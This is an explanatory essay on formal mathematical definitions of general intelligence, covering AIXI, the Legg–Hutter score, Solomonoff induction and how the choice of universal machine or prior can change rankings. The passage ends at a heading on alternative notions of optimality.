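# Formal Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence and the Dispute over a Godlike Optimiser

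## The question, the basic terms and five tests for a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg developed the fullest mathematical attempt in the 2000s. It has two parts. AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, a perfect learner and planner that no computer can run. The Legg–Hutter score measures the intelligence of any agent, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

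There is dispute over whether this mathematics exactly defines superhuman general intelligence, and over whether engineers could build what it defines, or forecasters can at least treat it as where AI is heading. A person can accept the definition and still deny that it describes any possible machine. Physicists can define the most efficient heat engine that nature allows, but nobody has built one because it would have to run infinitely slowly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *From AGI to ASI* that the theory of AIXI may resemble thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

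### An informal definition

The mathematics began as a definition in plain English. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They range from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity" to Edwin Boring's view that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

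That sentence deliberately leaves out memory, reasoning and learning. In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that formalises it, Legg and Hutter (2007) treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are in a given machine. The agreement they report is partly a product of selection, because they build on ten definitions that they think already share a perspective. Woodrow's definition fits less easily. Psychologists disagree about whether intelligence means learning quickly, as a young child does, or being able to do a lot, as an adult can. Legg and Hutter settle the matter by asking how quickly an agent comes to do well on the problem it faces.

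### The working vocabulary

A small gambling game from Legg and Hutter illustrates most of the terms. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and everything that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is an action. The environment then returns an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (one dollar or zero), and the next round begins.

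A policy is the rule that maps the history so far to the next action. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it wins half the rounds, while "always guess none" wins a quarter. A cleverer policy counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. The agent's only fixed aim is to collect reward, so someone can give it a different goal by changing what the environment rewards, as an animal trainer does with treats.

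Rewards arrive over time, so we have to choose how much future rewards should count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round from the start, while another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. The standard way to decide between them is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a constant factor below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.004. Changing the factor can change which agent counts as better.

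The remaining terms come from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, in which a head moves along an endless tape and reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. A universal machine can run any program, including one written for another machine if it also has a translator. For example, a laptop can run games written for a 1980s console by using an emulator. The formal definitions of intelligence require someone to choose one universal machine as the reference.

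The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a few lines of code can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has seen any evidence. Nearly everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that produces the same four numbers and then 58. The four numbers fit both answers equally well, and the reason to favour 10 is a preference for simple explanations. The universal prior makes that preference precise by giving every computable environment some weight and halving the weight for each extra bit in the environment's shortest program.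 An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

A function is computable if some program gives the right answer for every input and then stops. Multiplication is computable. The halting problem is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, and Turing proved that no program can solve it. Kolmogorov complexity is also incomputable, which makes AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score incomputable too.

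### AGI, ASI and universal AI

Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, distinguish three ideas that writers on advanced AI often conflate. They define AGI as a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that outperforms even large, well-organised groups of human experts in virtually every domain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does not qualify as ASI because it was superhuman at only one game. Universal AI, defined by AIXI, is the theoretical limit that real systems can only approach from below.

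Of these, only universal AI has an exact definition. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI and ASI in deliberately coarse terms and rely on the Legg–Hutter score to justify placing both on a single scale. That weakens the claim that mathematics has defined superhuman intelligence exactly. The mathematics defines the top of the scale, but AIXI provides no threshold for placing a particular superhuman system on it.

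The word "general" is also disputed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is superb at chess compared with other humans but poor compared with a chess program. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had already made this argument in public, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported. Hassabis calls a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they know the difference and that humans are neither general nor universal, because their finite memory and attention limit them to a sliver of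 the possible problems. The dispute is partly about words, but its substantive question is whether an ability that would need unlimited resources is informative about a system with limited ones.

A fourth idea, the "godlike optimiser", is not part of the theory. An optimiser is a system whose behaviour is well described as choosing whatever best serves one stable goal, as a chess program picks moves to win. A godlike optimiser is one imagined to reach nearly the best possible outcome for any goal in any situation. The phrase is mostly a label for a picture that some arguments about superintelligence rely on. Genewein and colleagues reject this picture for ASI, which they describe as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Even AIXI does not fit the picture, because it earns the highest reward on average across environments but can do badly in a particular one.

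Legg and Hutter use an example to show that an intelligent choice can end badly. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes", and the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have survived. Intelligence in the formal sense means making the choice with the best prospects given what the agent knows, and it cannot supply knowledge that the evidence does not contain.

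### A phrase that sounds exact

A phrase such as "the most intelligent agent possible" may not refer to anything, even though it looks as if it must. A simpler example is "the largest number nameable in ten words", where the numbers are whole numbers. English has finitely many words, and so finitely many ten-word phrases, so one of the numbers they name must be the largest. But "one more than the largest number nameable in ten words" is itself a ten-word phrase, and it names a larger number, so the definition contradicts itself.

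This puzzle is known as the Berry paradox, after the librarian to whom Bertrand Russell credited it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a version with 1,000 characters instead of ten words in *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?* He argues that English has no reliable rule for converting a phrase into the number it names, or even for deciding whether it names one. Replacing English with a precise notation resolves the paradox.

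The mathematician Tibor Radó did this in 1962 with the Busy Beaver numbers. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of states is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with that many states takes before stopping, when started on a blank tape. Machines that never stop are excluded. There are finitely many such machines, so the maximum exists. But no program can calculate these numbers for every size of machine, because it would then solve the halting problem, since any machine still running after the maximum number of steps will never stop.

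Some individual Busy Beaver values can still be proved. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that the number for five states is 47,176,870, after a computer-checked analysis of 181,385,789 machines. They also report that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value for 748 states. So a definition can fix a number even if no general method can calculate such numbers and ordinary mathematics cannot prove its value. To claim that AIXI's definition is exact, its defenders need to show only that AIXI is well defined, not that it is computable.

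### Five tests

A definition of intelligence should be judged by whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, because no such definition is simply true or false. This standard comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose method *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies to intelligence. Carnap looked for similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether a definition is feasible, internally consistent and assessable. Five questions cover most of what matters here, including the effect of arbitrary choices, which is on neither list.

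One test is whether the definition picks out a single object or value. The phrase about ten words fails, and the Busy Beaver number for five states passes. "The most intelligent agent possible" fails as it stands because it doesn't specify the candidate agents or a rule for scoring them. Even with a rule, there may be no best candidate, just as there is no largest whole number.

One test is whether a definition survives a change in its arbitrary choices. Some choices are harmless, such as measuring people in feet instead of metres, which changes every figure but not the order of heights. Other choices matter a great deal. The Busy Beaver number for two states is 6 if the machines use two symbols, 38 if they use three and 3,932,964 if they use four. The worry about the Legg–Hutter score is the choice of reference machine, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different machine can change which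 of two agents counts as more intelligent.

One test is whether a definition is operational, meaning that it comes with a procedure for deciding, or at least estimating, whether a real system meets it. Legg and Hutter deny that a good definition must be operational, and give randomness as an example. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity at all, which nobody can check in full. If they instead defined it as a sequence that passes a certain list of statistical tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes every one. Goldfeder and colleagues take the opposite view and call an unmeasurable definition "not really much of a definition at all". A concept can be worth having even if no one can measure it, but an engineer who wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's needs a measurement.

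Does the definition apply to a finite machine inside the world? Real computers have limited memory, take time to compute and can overheat or lose power. A machine like this is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on and can be changed by that world. In the theory of AIXI, the agent is outside its environment and has unlimited computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg–Hutter definition as "not feasible" because, they argue, no finite machine could be strong in all computable environments. This is a good objection to making a high score an engineering target, but a weaker one to using the score as a measure, because even a finite program that acts at random has a score.

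A definition should also match what people mean by general intelligence. Chen shows that being exact, simple and easy to test is not enough, since a definition of intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be all three. A definition can depart from ordinary use if the benefits justify it. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once included whales until zoologists narrowed it, with good results. Legg and Hutter were themselves unsure how far their score departs from ordinary use. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, and in 2007 they wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine-learning algorithms of the day. They thought this would be hard to know without experiments.

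## Writing the definition: AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

A formula for "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" must specify what passes between the agent and the environment, how to add up rewards, which environments count and how much each one counts. AIXI is the agent that does best by those rules. In the current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) build AIXI from three older theories: sequential decision theory, which deals with choices whose consequences unfold over time; Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence; and algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length.

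### The interface and the rewards

The agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols from fixed, finite lists. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the actions are left, right, up and down, and the environment can return (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3). The word is the observation and the number is the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

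A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each possible history. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. An agent can be a person pressing keys or a mathematical function that no computer could calculate, such as AIXI.

Every reward lies between 0 and 1. That isn't enough by itself, because an agent that earns 0.1 at every step for ever and an agent that earns 0.9 both accumulate an infinite total. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use discounting and rescale the result:

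return = (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The multiplier 1 − γ makes the return 1 for an agent that earns the maximum reward at every step, so the two agents above get 0.1 and 0.9. The value of a policy in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected return, which is the average return over all possible histories, weighted by their probability.

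Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a fixed discount factor because it limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, the agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They dropped discounting and instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Leike and Hutter returned to discounting in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), but they allow any scheme in which the weights on future rewards add up to a finite number.

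### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean all computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test. Computable environments can still be unpredictable. A program can calculate that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, even though no program can predict how the next toss will land. Leike and Hutter use a slightly larger class that includes environments that may stop responding, which one can interpret as the agent's death.

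There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The universal prior gives each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter traces this choice to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and to Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. The weights sum to at most 1 because no valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another.

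A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its description is very long, but an agent can succeed in it by doing nothing. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the agent has to work out which world it is in, and Occam's razor applies to such guesses.

### Solomonoff induction

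The same weights also solve the simpler problem of predicting a sequence without acting on it. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, published the solution in 1964. His solution uses a universal machine that reads its program from a series of fair coin flips, so any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the sequence x. Once x has appeared, the probability that y comes next is M(xy) divided by M(x).

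Hutter's slides use the digits 14159265358979… as an example. A forecaster who only counts how often each digit occurs would give every digit about a 1/10 chance of coming next. But a short program can print these digits by computing π. Once the sequence is much longer than that program, the program dominates M, and M predicts the next digit of π with near certainty.

A second way to get almost the same predictor is to average the predictions of all computable environments, using the simplicity weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives this mixture as

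ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ

where Σ means "add up over every μ". The mixture ξ (xi) and Solomonoff's M agree up to a constant factor.

The main guarantee, as Leike and Hutter state it, is that Solomonoff's method makes at most K wrong predictions on any deterministic, computable sequence of zeros and ones, where K is the complexity of the whole sequence. The shortest program for the sequence turns up with probability 2^(−K), so the probability M assigns to the true sequence never falls below that value. When the method predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability of the true sequence, and more than K errors would push it below 2^(−K).

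A sequence with a 200-bit program therefore causes at most 200 errors, even if it runs for ever. However, those errors could all come at the start, so the first 200 predictions could all be wrong. This makes the guarantee weak for short sequences with complicated sources.

### Learning and planning

AIXI uses the same kind of learning in environments that respond to its actions. After each step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of the latest observation in that environment and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. If the observation was impossible in some environment, that environment's weight drops to zero.

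Suppose the game is to guess how many of two coins land heads, and the program for rigged coins that always land heads is ten bits longer than the program for fair coins. The rigged game then starts with 1/1,024 of the fair game's weight. Fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time, so each round with two heads multiplies the rigged game's relative weight by four. After five such rounds, the two games have equal weight. If these are the only possibilities, guessing two heads now has a 0.625 chance of winning the next round, compared with 0.25 for guessing one head.

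Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the learning and the planning into one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k.
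- q is a program that stands for one possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is the chosen universal machine, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what it outputs when it runs q and feeds it the actions a₁ to aₘ.
- max(aₘ) takes the largest value that any choice of aₘ can give, and argmax(aₖ) picks the action that gives the largest value.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) adds up over every observation and reward that could come at step k.

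AIXI learns through the sum over q, which includes only programs that reproduce the whole history so far. A program drops out as soon as it gets an observation or reward wrong. The remaining programs determine how likely each possible future is, with shorter programs counting for more. Although every q is deterministic, the sum also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

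The rest of the formula describes how the agent plans. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses, sees what happens and then chooses again. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent can look through a window to see where it is before opening one. The agent would win only half the time if it had to fix both actions in advance, but it always wins if it can choose the door after looking. Chess programs alternate in a similar way, except that they assume the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

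AIXI looks through the window only because the information raises later rewards, since looking earns no reward itself. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity, and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

Kim and Lee define AIXI more compactly as the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. Their version uses discounting, while Hutter's one-line formula uses a fixed lifetime. In both versions, AIXI plans perfectly for the weighted average of all computable environments, as if that average were the world.

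### The score, with a worked example

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The Legg–Hutter score multiplies the value of a policy π in each computable environment μ by that environment's weight and adds up the results. V(π, μ) stands for "ability to achieve goals", and the sum over all μ stands for "a wide range of environments".

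Consider a world with only three possible environments, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In each environment, a light comes on, the agent pulls a left or a right lever once, and the game ends with a reward. Policy A always pulls left and earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three environments. Policy B always pulls right and earns 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Their scores are:

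Υ(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5125

Υ(B) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5375

B scores higher, although A does far better in the simplest environment. An agent that ignored the light should pull right.

Now suppose the light is green in the 1-bit and 2-bit environments and red in the 3-bit environment. If the agent sees green, it can rule out the 3-bit environment, and the remaining weights, 0.5 and 0.25, rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. Pulling left now has an expected reward of about 0.67, and pulling right about 0.57. The best action has changed from right to left, even though the observation removed only the environment with the smallest weight. If the agent sees red, only the 3-bit environment remains, and it should pull right.

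| Policy | 1-bit environment | 2-bit environment | 3-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| B: always right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 |
| C: left on green, right on red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6125 |
| D: right on green, left on red | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4375 |

These are the only four policies that don't involve chance, and choosing at random between them only averages their scores. Policy C is therefore the AIXI of this small world. It still earns 0.2 in the 2-bit environment, where B earns 0.9. An agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 0.9 in all three and score 0.7875. No policy can do this, because the light is green in both the 1-bit and 2-bit environments.

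### What is proved

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score by construction, provided that AIXI and the score use the same universal machine. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across environments, which equals its value in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in ξ. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. The result therefore shows that the two definitions are consistent with each other, but it is not independent evidence that either one captures intelligence.

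A best policy does not always exist, so its existence has to be proved. Suppose a jar gives a reward of 1 − 1/n if the agent opens it at step n, and nothing after that. Opening it at step 2 gives 0.5, and opening it at step 10 gives 0.9. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing, so there is no best policy. Hutter's slides summarise this as "Immortal agents are lazy." The jar's total reward never exceeds 1, which meets Legg and Hutter's original condition, so that condition cannot guarantee a best policy in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best time to open the jar is step 5.

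Leike and Hutter give sufficient conditions for an optimal policy to exist for every environment in their class and for the mixture ξ: rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the lists of actions, observations and rewards are finite. The policy need not be unique, because the agent can take either of two actions that have exactly the same expected reward. "AIXI" therefore strictly names a set of policies that share the top score. By the first of the five tests, the definition picks out a single highest score once the machine and the discounting are fixed, but not always a single agent.

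Stronger claims about AIXI have not held up. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem on this kind of convergence does not apply to the class of all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would almost surely eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that rules this out. The proof shows that, for any margin below 0.25, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to eventually stay within that margin of the best achievable value in every computable environment.

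AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may not explore enough to discover better ones. Kim and Lee designed another idealised agent, AIQI, that sometimes acts at random. It predicts the return from each action directly, without modelling the environment. They prove that it can eventually stay as close to optimal as its designer chooses, provided that the predictors it considers include a correct one for its own future returns. AIXI's score is still at least as high as AIQI's because the score also counts the reward lost while exploring, so the agent with the highest score need not have the best long-run guarantee.

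Another merit claimed for AIXI, in Hutter's 2012 overview, is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has this property, however bad, so it does not set AIXI apart. For any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first for the action on which they differ and punishes the second.

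### A learning method, not a trained model

Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. The fair measure is average performance over a whole lifetime, including the period of learning. To compare AIXI with a finished language model at some task, we would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

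Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. It would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn to see, speak and move. Without a teacher, it "would simply run out of battery". It would also lose its first game of chess to any decent chess program because it wouldn't know the rules.

Genewein and colleagues accept that, even with equal training data, a more specialised method, such as training a large transformer (the usual architecture for language models), may do better than AIXI on a given set of tests. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tests widens towards all computable tasks. The theory is therefore hard to refute with any benchmark result, and it predicts little about which method will do best on the tasks people actually set.

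### The case for the score

Legg and Hutter's main argument for their score is that it does not refer to humans. An IQ score compares a person with a population, which would be awkward for machines whose abilities could differ by many orders of magnitude and would change every year. The choice of questions on an IQ test also reflects what people consider important. The Legg–Hutter score is an absolute number, and its tasks come from the theory of computation, where every proposed general model of computing has turned out to have the same power. However, the choice of universal machine is arbitrary.

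Legg and Hutter also argue that the score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. A better agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. Its table does not include its own previous action, so it misses some easy patterns, such as a reward given only for alternating between "up" and "down". An agent whose table covers the last two steps can learn to alternate.

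Both table-keepers fail in an environment that works like a playground slide. In the first round, an agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 1/32, or climb for no reward and collect 1/4 by sliding down in the next round. Resting in both rounds yields only 3/64 in total. An agent that looks one reward ahead mostly rests, and an agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter conclude that each of these agents scores higher than the one before, because each can exploit more of the regularities in its surroundings. They reached this order by reasoning about the agents, without calculating any scores, and they concede that ordering more complex agents is usually difficult.

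Their best-known example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played at the highest level. They give it a very low score, below that of the simple table-keeper. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. The low score agrees with the ordinary view that a chess computer is extremely good at one thing but not generally intelligent.

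The same arithmetic applies to other human accomplishments. If the rules of chess took 500 bits to describe on the reference machine, perfect play would add at most 2^(−500) to the score, a decimal point followed by 150 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Translating a novel or running a laboratory would presumably take far more bits to specify. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that environments with short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. They can reply that an agent able to learn a trade from scratch would also learn simple regularities, and would get its score from those. But the score gives almost no direct credit for the trade itself, which is usually what an employer or forecaster wants to know about.

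## Checking whether the score depends on arbitrary choices

The scores in the three-environment example depended on the lengths of three programs, and another universal machine would give those programs different lengths. Suppose the complexities are 1, 3 and 3 bits instead of 1, 2 and 3. The weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, and the two policies that ignore the light now score:

Υ(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4875

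Υ(B) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.425

Adding one bit to one program puts A ahead of B, which previously led by 0.5375 to 0.5125. The policies and environments have not changed.

A new machine can also change which policy is best. If the original 1-bit and 2-bit environments swap lengths, B scores 0.6625 and beats the former winner, C, which scores 0.4375. But C (left on green, right on red) outranks A whatever the weights, because it earns at least as much as A in all three environments and more in one. So it matters whether the full class of computable environments also has comparisons that hold on every machine, and how far a badly chosen machine can distort the others.

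### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Suppose one universal machine needs a 50-bit translator to run another's programs. A sequence with a 200-bit program on the second machine then has a program of at most 250 bits on the first. Solomonoff's method therefore makes at most 250 errors using the first machine, compared with at most 200 using the second, however long the sequence runs.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. An ordinary machine gives the recorded results of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints that same string if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It is just as universal as the first, yet it gives the string a probability above 1/2. Even this does a predictor little harm, because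 every other program gets only one bit longer and the limit on errors rises by one.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. A predictor that guesses the wrong bit sees the right one a moment later, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Someone convinced that the lift in their building will fall takes the stairs every day, and so never gets the evidence that would change their mind. AIXI can likewise hold a mistaken starting belief about an untried action forever.

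### Rigging the machine

Leike and Hutter exploit this weakness by constructing universal priors that make AIXI misbehave. Their indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a key, with one bit for each step. It swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the bit is 1, and runs the rest of the program as usual.

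With a lifetime of two steps, there are four keys of equal weight. Each key turns "left, left" into a different one of the four possible pairs of actions, and the same is true of "right, left". The agent's choices therefore make no difference to the rewards it expects. Every policy ties for the highest score, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is fairly easy to dismiss, because an agent that acts once a second would need a key of 86,400 bits for a single day, and the trick fails if the agent runs for longer than the key covers. Leike and Hutter add that prediction has a similar weakness, since a predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than m bits.

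The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version that starts with any computable policy, such as "always do nothing". Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. The copies get 99.9% of the weight and the originals get 0.1%. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

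Suppose AIXI expects a return of 0.05 from doing nothing. This figure is the same in the copies and the originals, because they differ only after a disobedient action. Suppose some other action would return 0.9 in the originals, which have a weight of 0.001, and 0 in the copies. Its expected return is then 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so AIXI does nothing. The weights stay the same at the next step, because the copies and the originals predict the same observations as long as AIXI obeys. AIXI can take another action only if its expected return from doing nothing falls to 0.001 or below.

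AIXI can therefore fail at very easy tasks. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3. With a dogmatic prior built around that policy, AIXI keeps following it and does worse than guessing by coin flip, which would average 1/2. An AIXI that counts only the next reward avoids this failure because it ignores later punishments.

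The rigged machine can also be very close to an ordinary one. With a threshold of 1/1000, it needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. Ten extra bits cause a predictor to make at most ten more errors, but they can keep an agent from ever acting.

Leike's thesis adds a machine that causes trouble for AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl follows a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates how well it will do. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside its normal work, and if it found one, every program would start to overestimate itself. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's outputs match an ordinary machine's. But Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds the proofs it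 needs and has no program to follow.

### What rigging does to the scores

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can get close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score if its prior is badly chosen, a result they label "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The lowest score belongs to an agent that plans as AIXI does, but for the least expected reward. No program can compute that agent, but a program that stores a long enough table of its first moves can come as close to its score as we like. If we build a dogmatic prior around such a program, AIXI imitates the program and scores close to the minimum when an ordinary machine is used to calculate the score.

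We can also manipulate the score without changing AIXI. Imagine an environment with two buttons, where the first press determines all later rewards. The good button gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the bad button gives 0. Give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all computable environments in the usual proportions. A deterministic policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on which button it presses first.

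We can make the good button the one AIXI would not press. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while a program that presses the good button and then does nothing forever scores above 0.999. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, including their example of doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right universal prior.

These results show what can happen, not that two sensible choices of machine would rank a human and a mouse differently. But anyone who relies on the score needs a reason to think that sensible choices would produce the same ranking, and no theorem provides one. The score is exact once we fix the machine, but it depends on that arbitrary choice, and having the top score means less than it seems to.

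### No free lunch

Weighting all environments equally would not solve the problem, because equal weights are possible only for a finite class of environments, and even then the score could not distinguish between agents. The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. They showed that all search methods that never check the same point twice have the same average performance over all possible problems on a finite domain.

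The same thing happens to an agent with two levers if each pull pays 0 or 1 and the payment can depend in any way on the pulls so far. Suppose the left lever has just paid 1. Among all the environments that fit this observation, exactly half pay 1 for pulling left again and half pay 0, and the same is true of pulling right. The observation doesn't help the agent choose its next pull, so a careful learner averages 0.5, the same as a random one.

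Bill Hibbard applied this argument to the Legg–Hutter score in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009). He adapted the score to finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. He also showed that the original score is biased unless the universal machine is constrained. Without a constraint, the machine can assign a one-bit program to an arbitrarily chosen environment, which gives that environment a weight of 1/2.

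Banning very short programs would prevent any one environment from dominating in this way, but it would not rule out the dogmatic prior, which spreads its bias over copies of every environment.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that general intelligence is impossible, because they average over every logically possible problem, and most of those have no pattern. In our world, a lever that has produced a reward ten times in a row will probably do so again. A measure of intelligence has to favour some regularities over others, or the ability to learn would not raise an agent's score. The Legg–Hutter score does this through its choice of universal machine, so that choice is a substantive claim about which regularities matter.

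### What "optimal" could mean instead

If the highest score depends on the machine, some other standard of optimality might not. Leike's thesis examines several, and the main ones are these:

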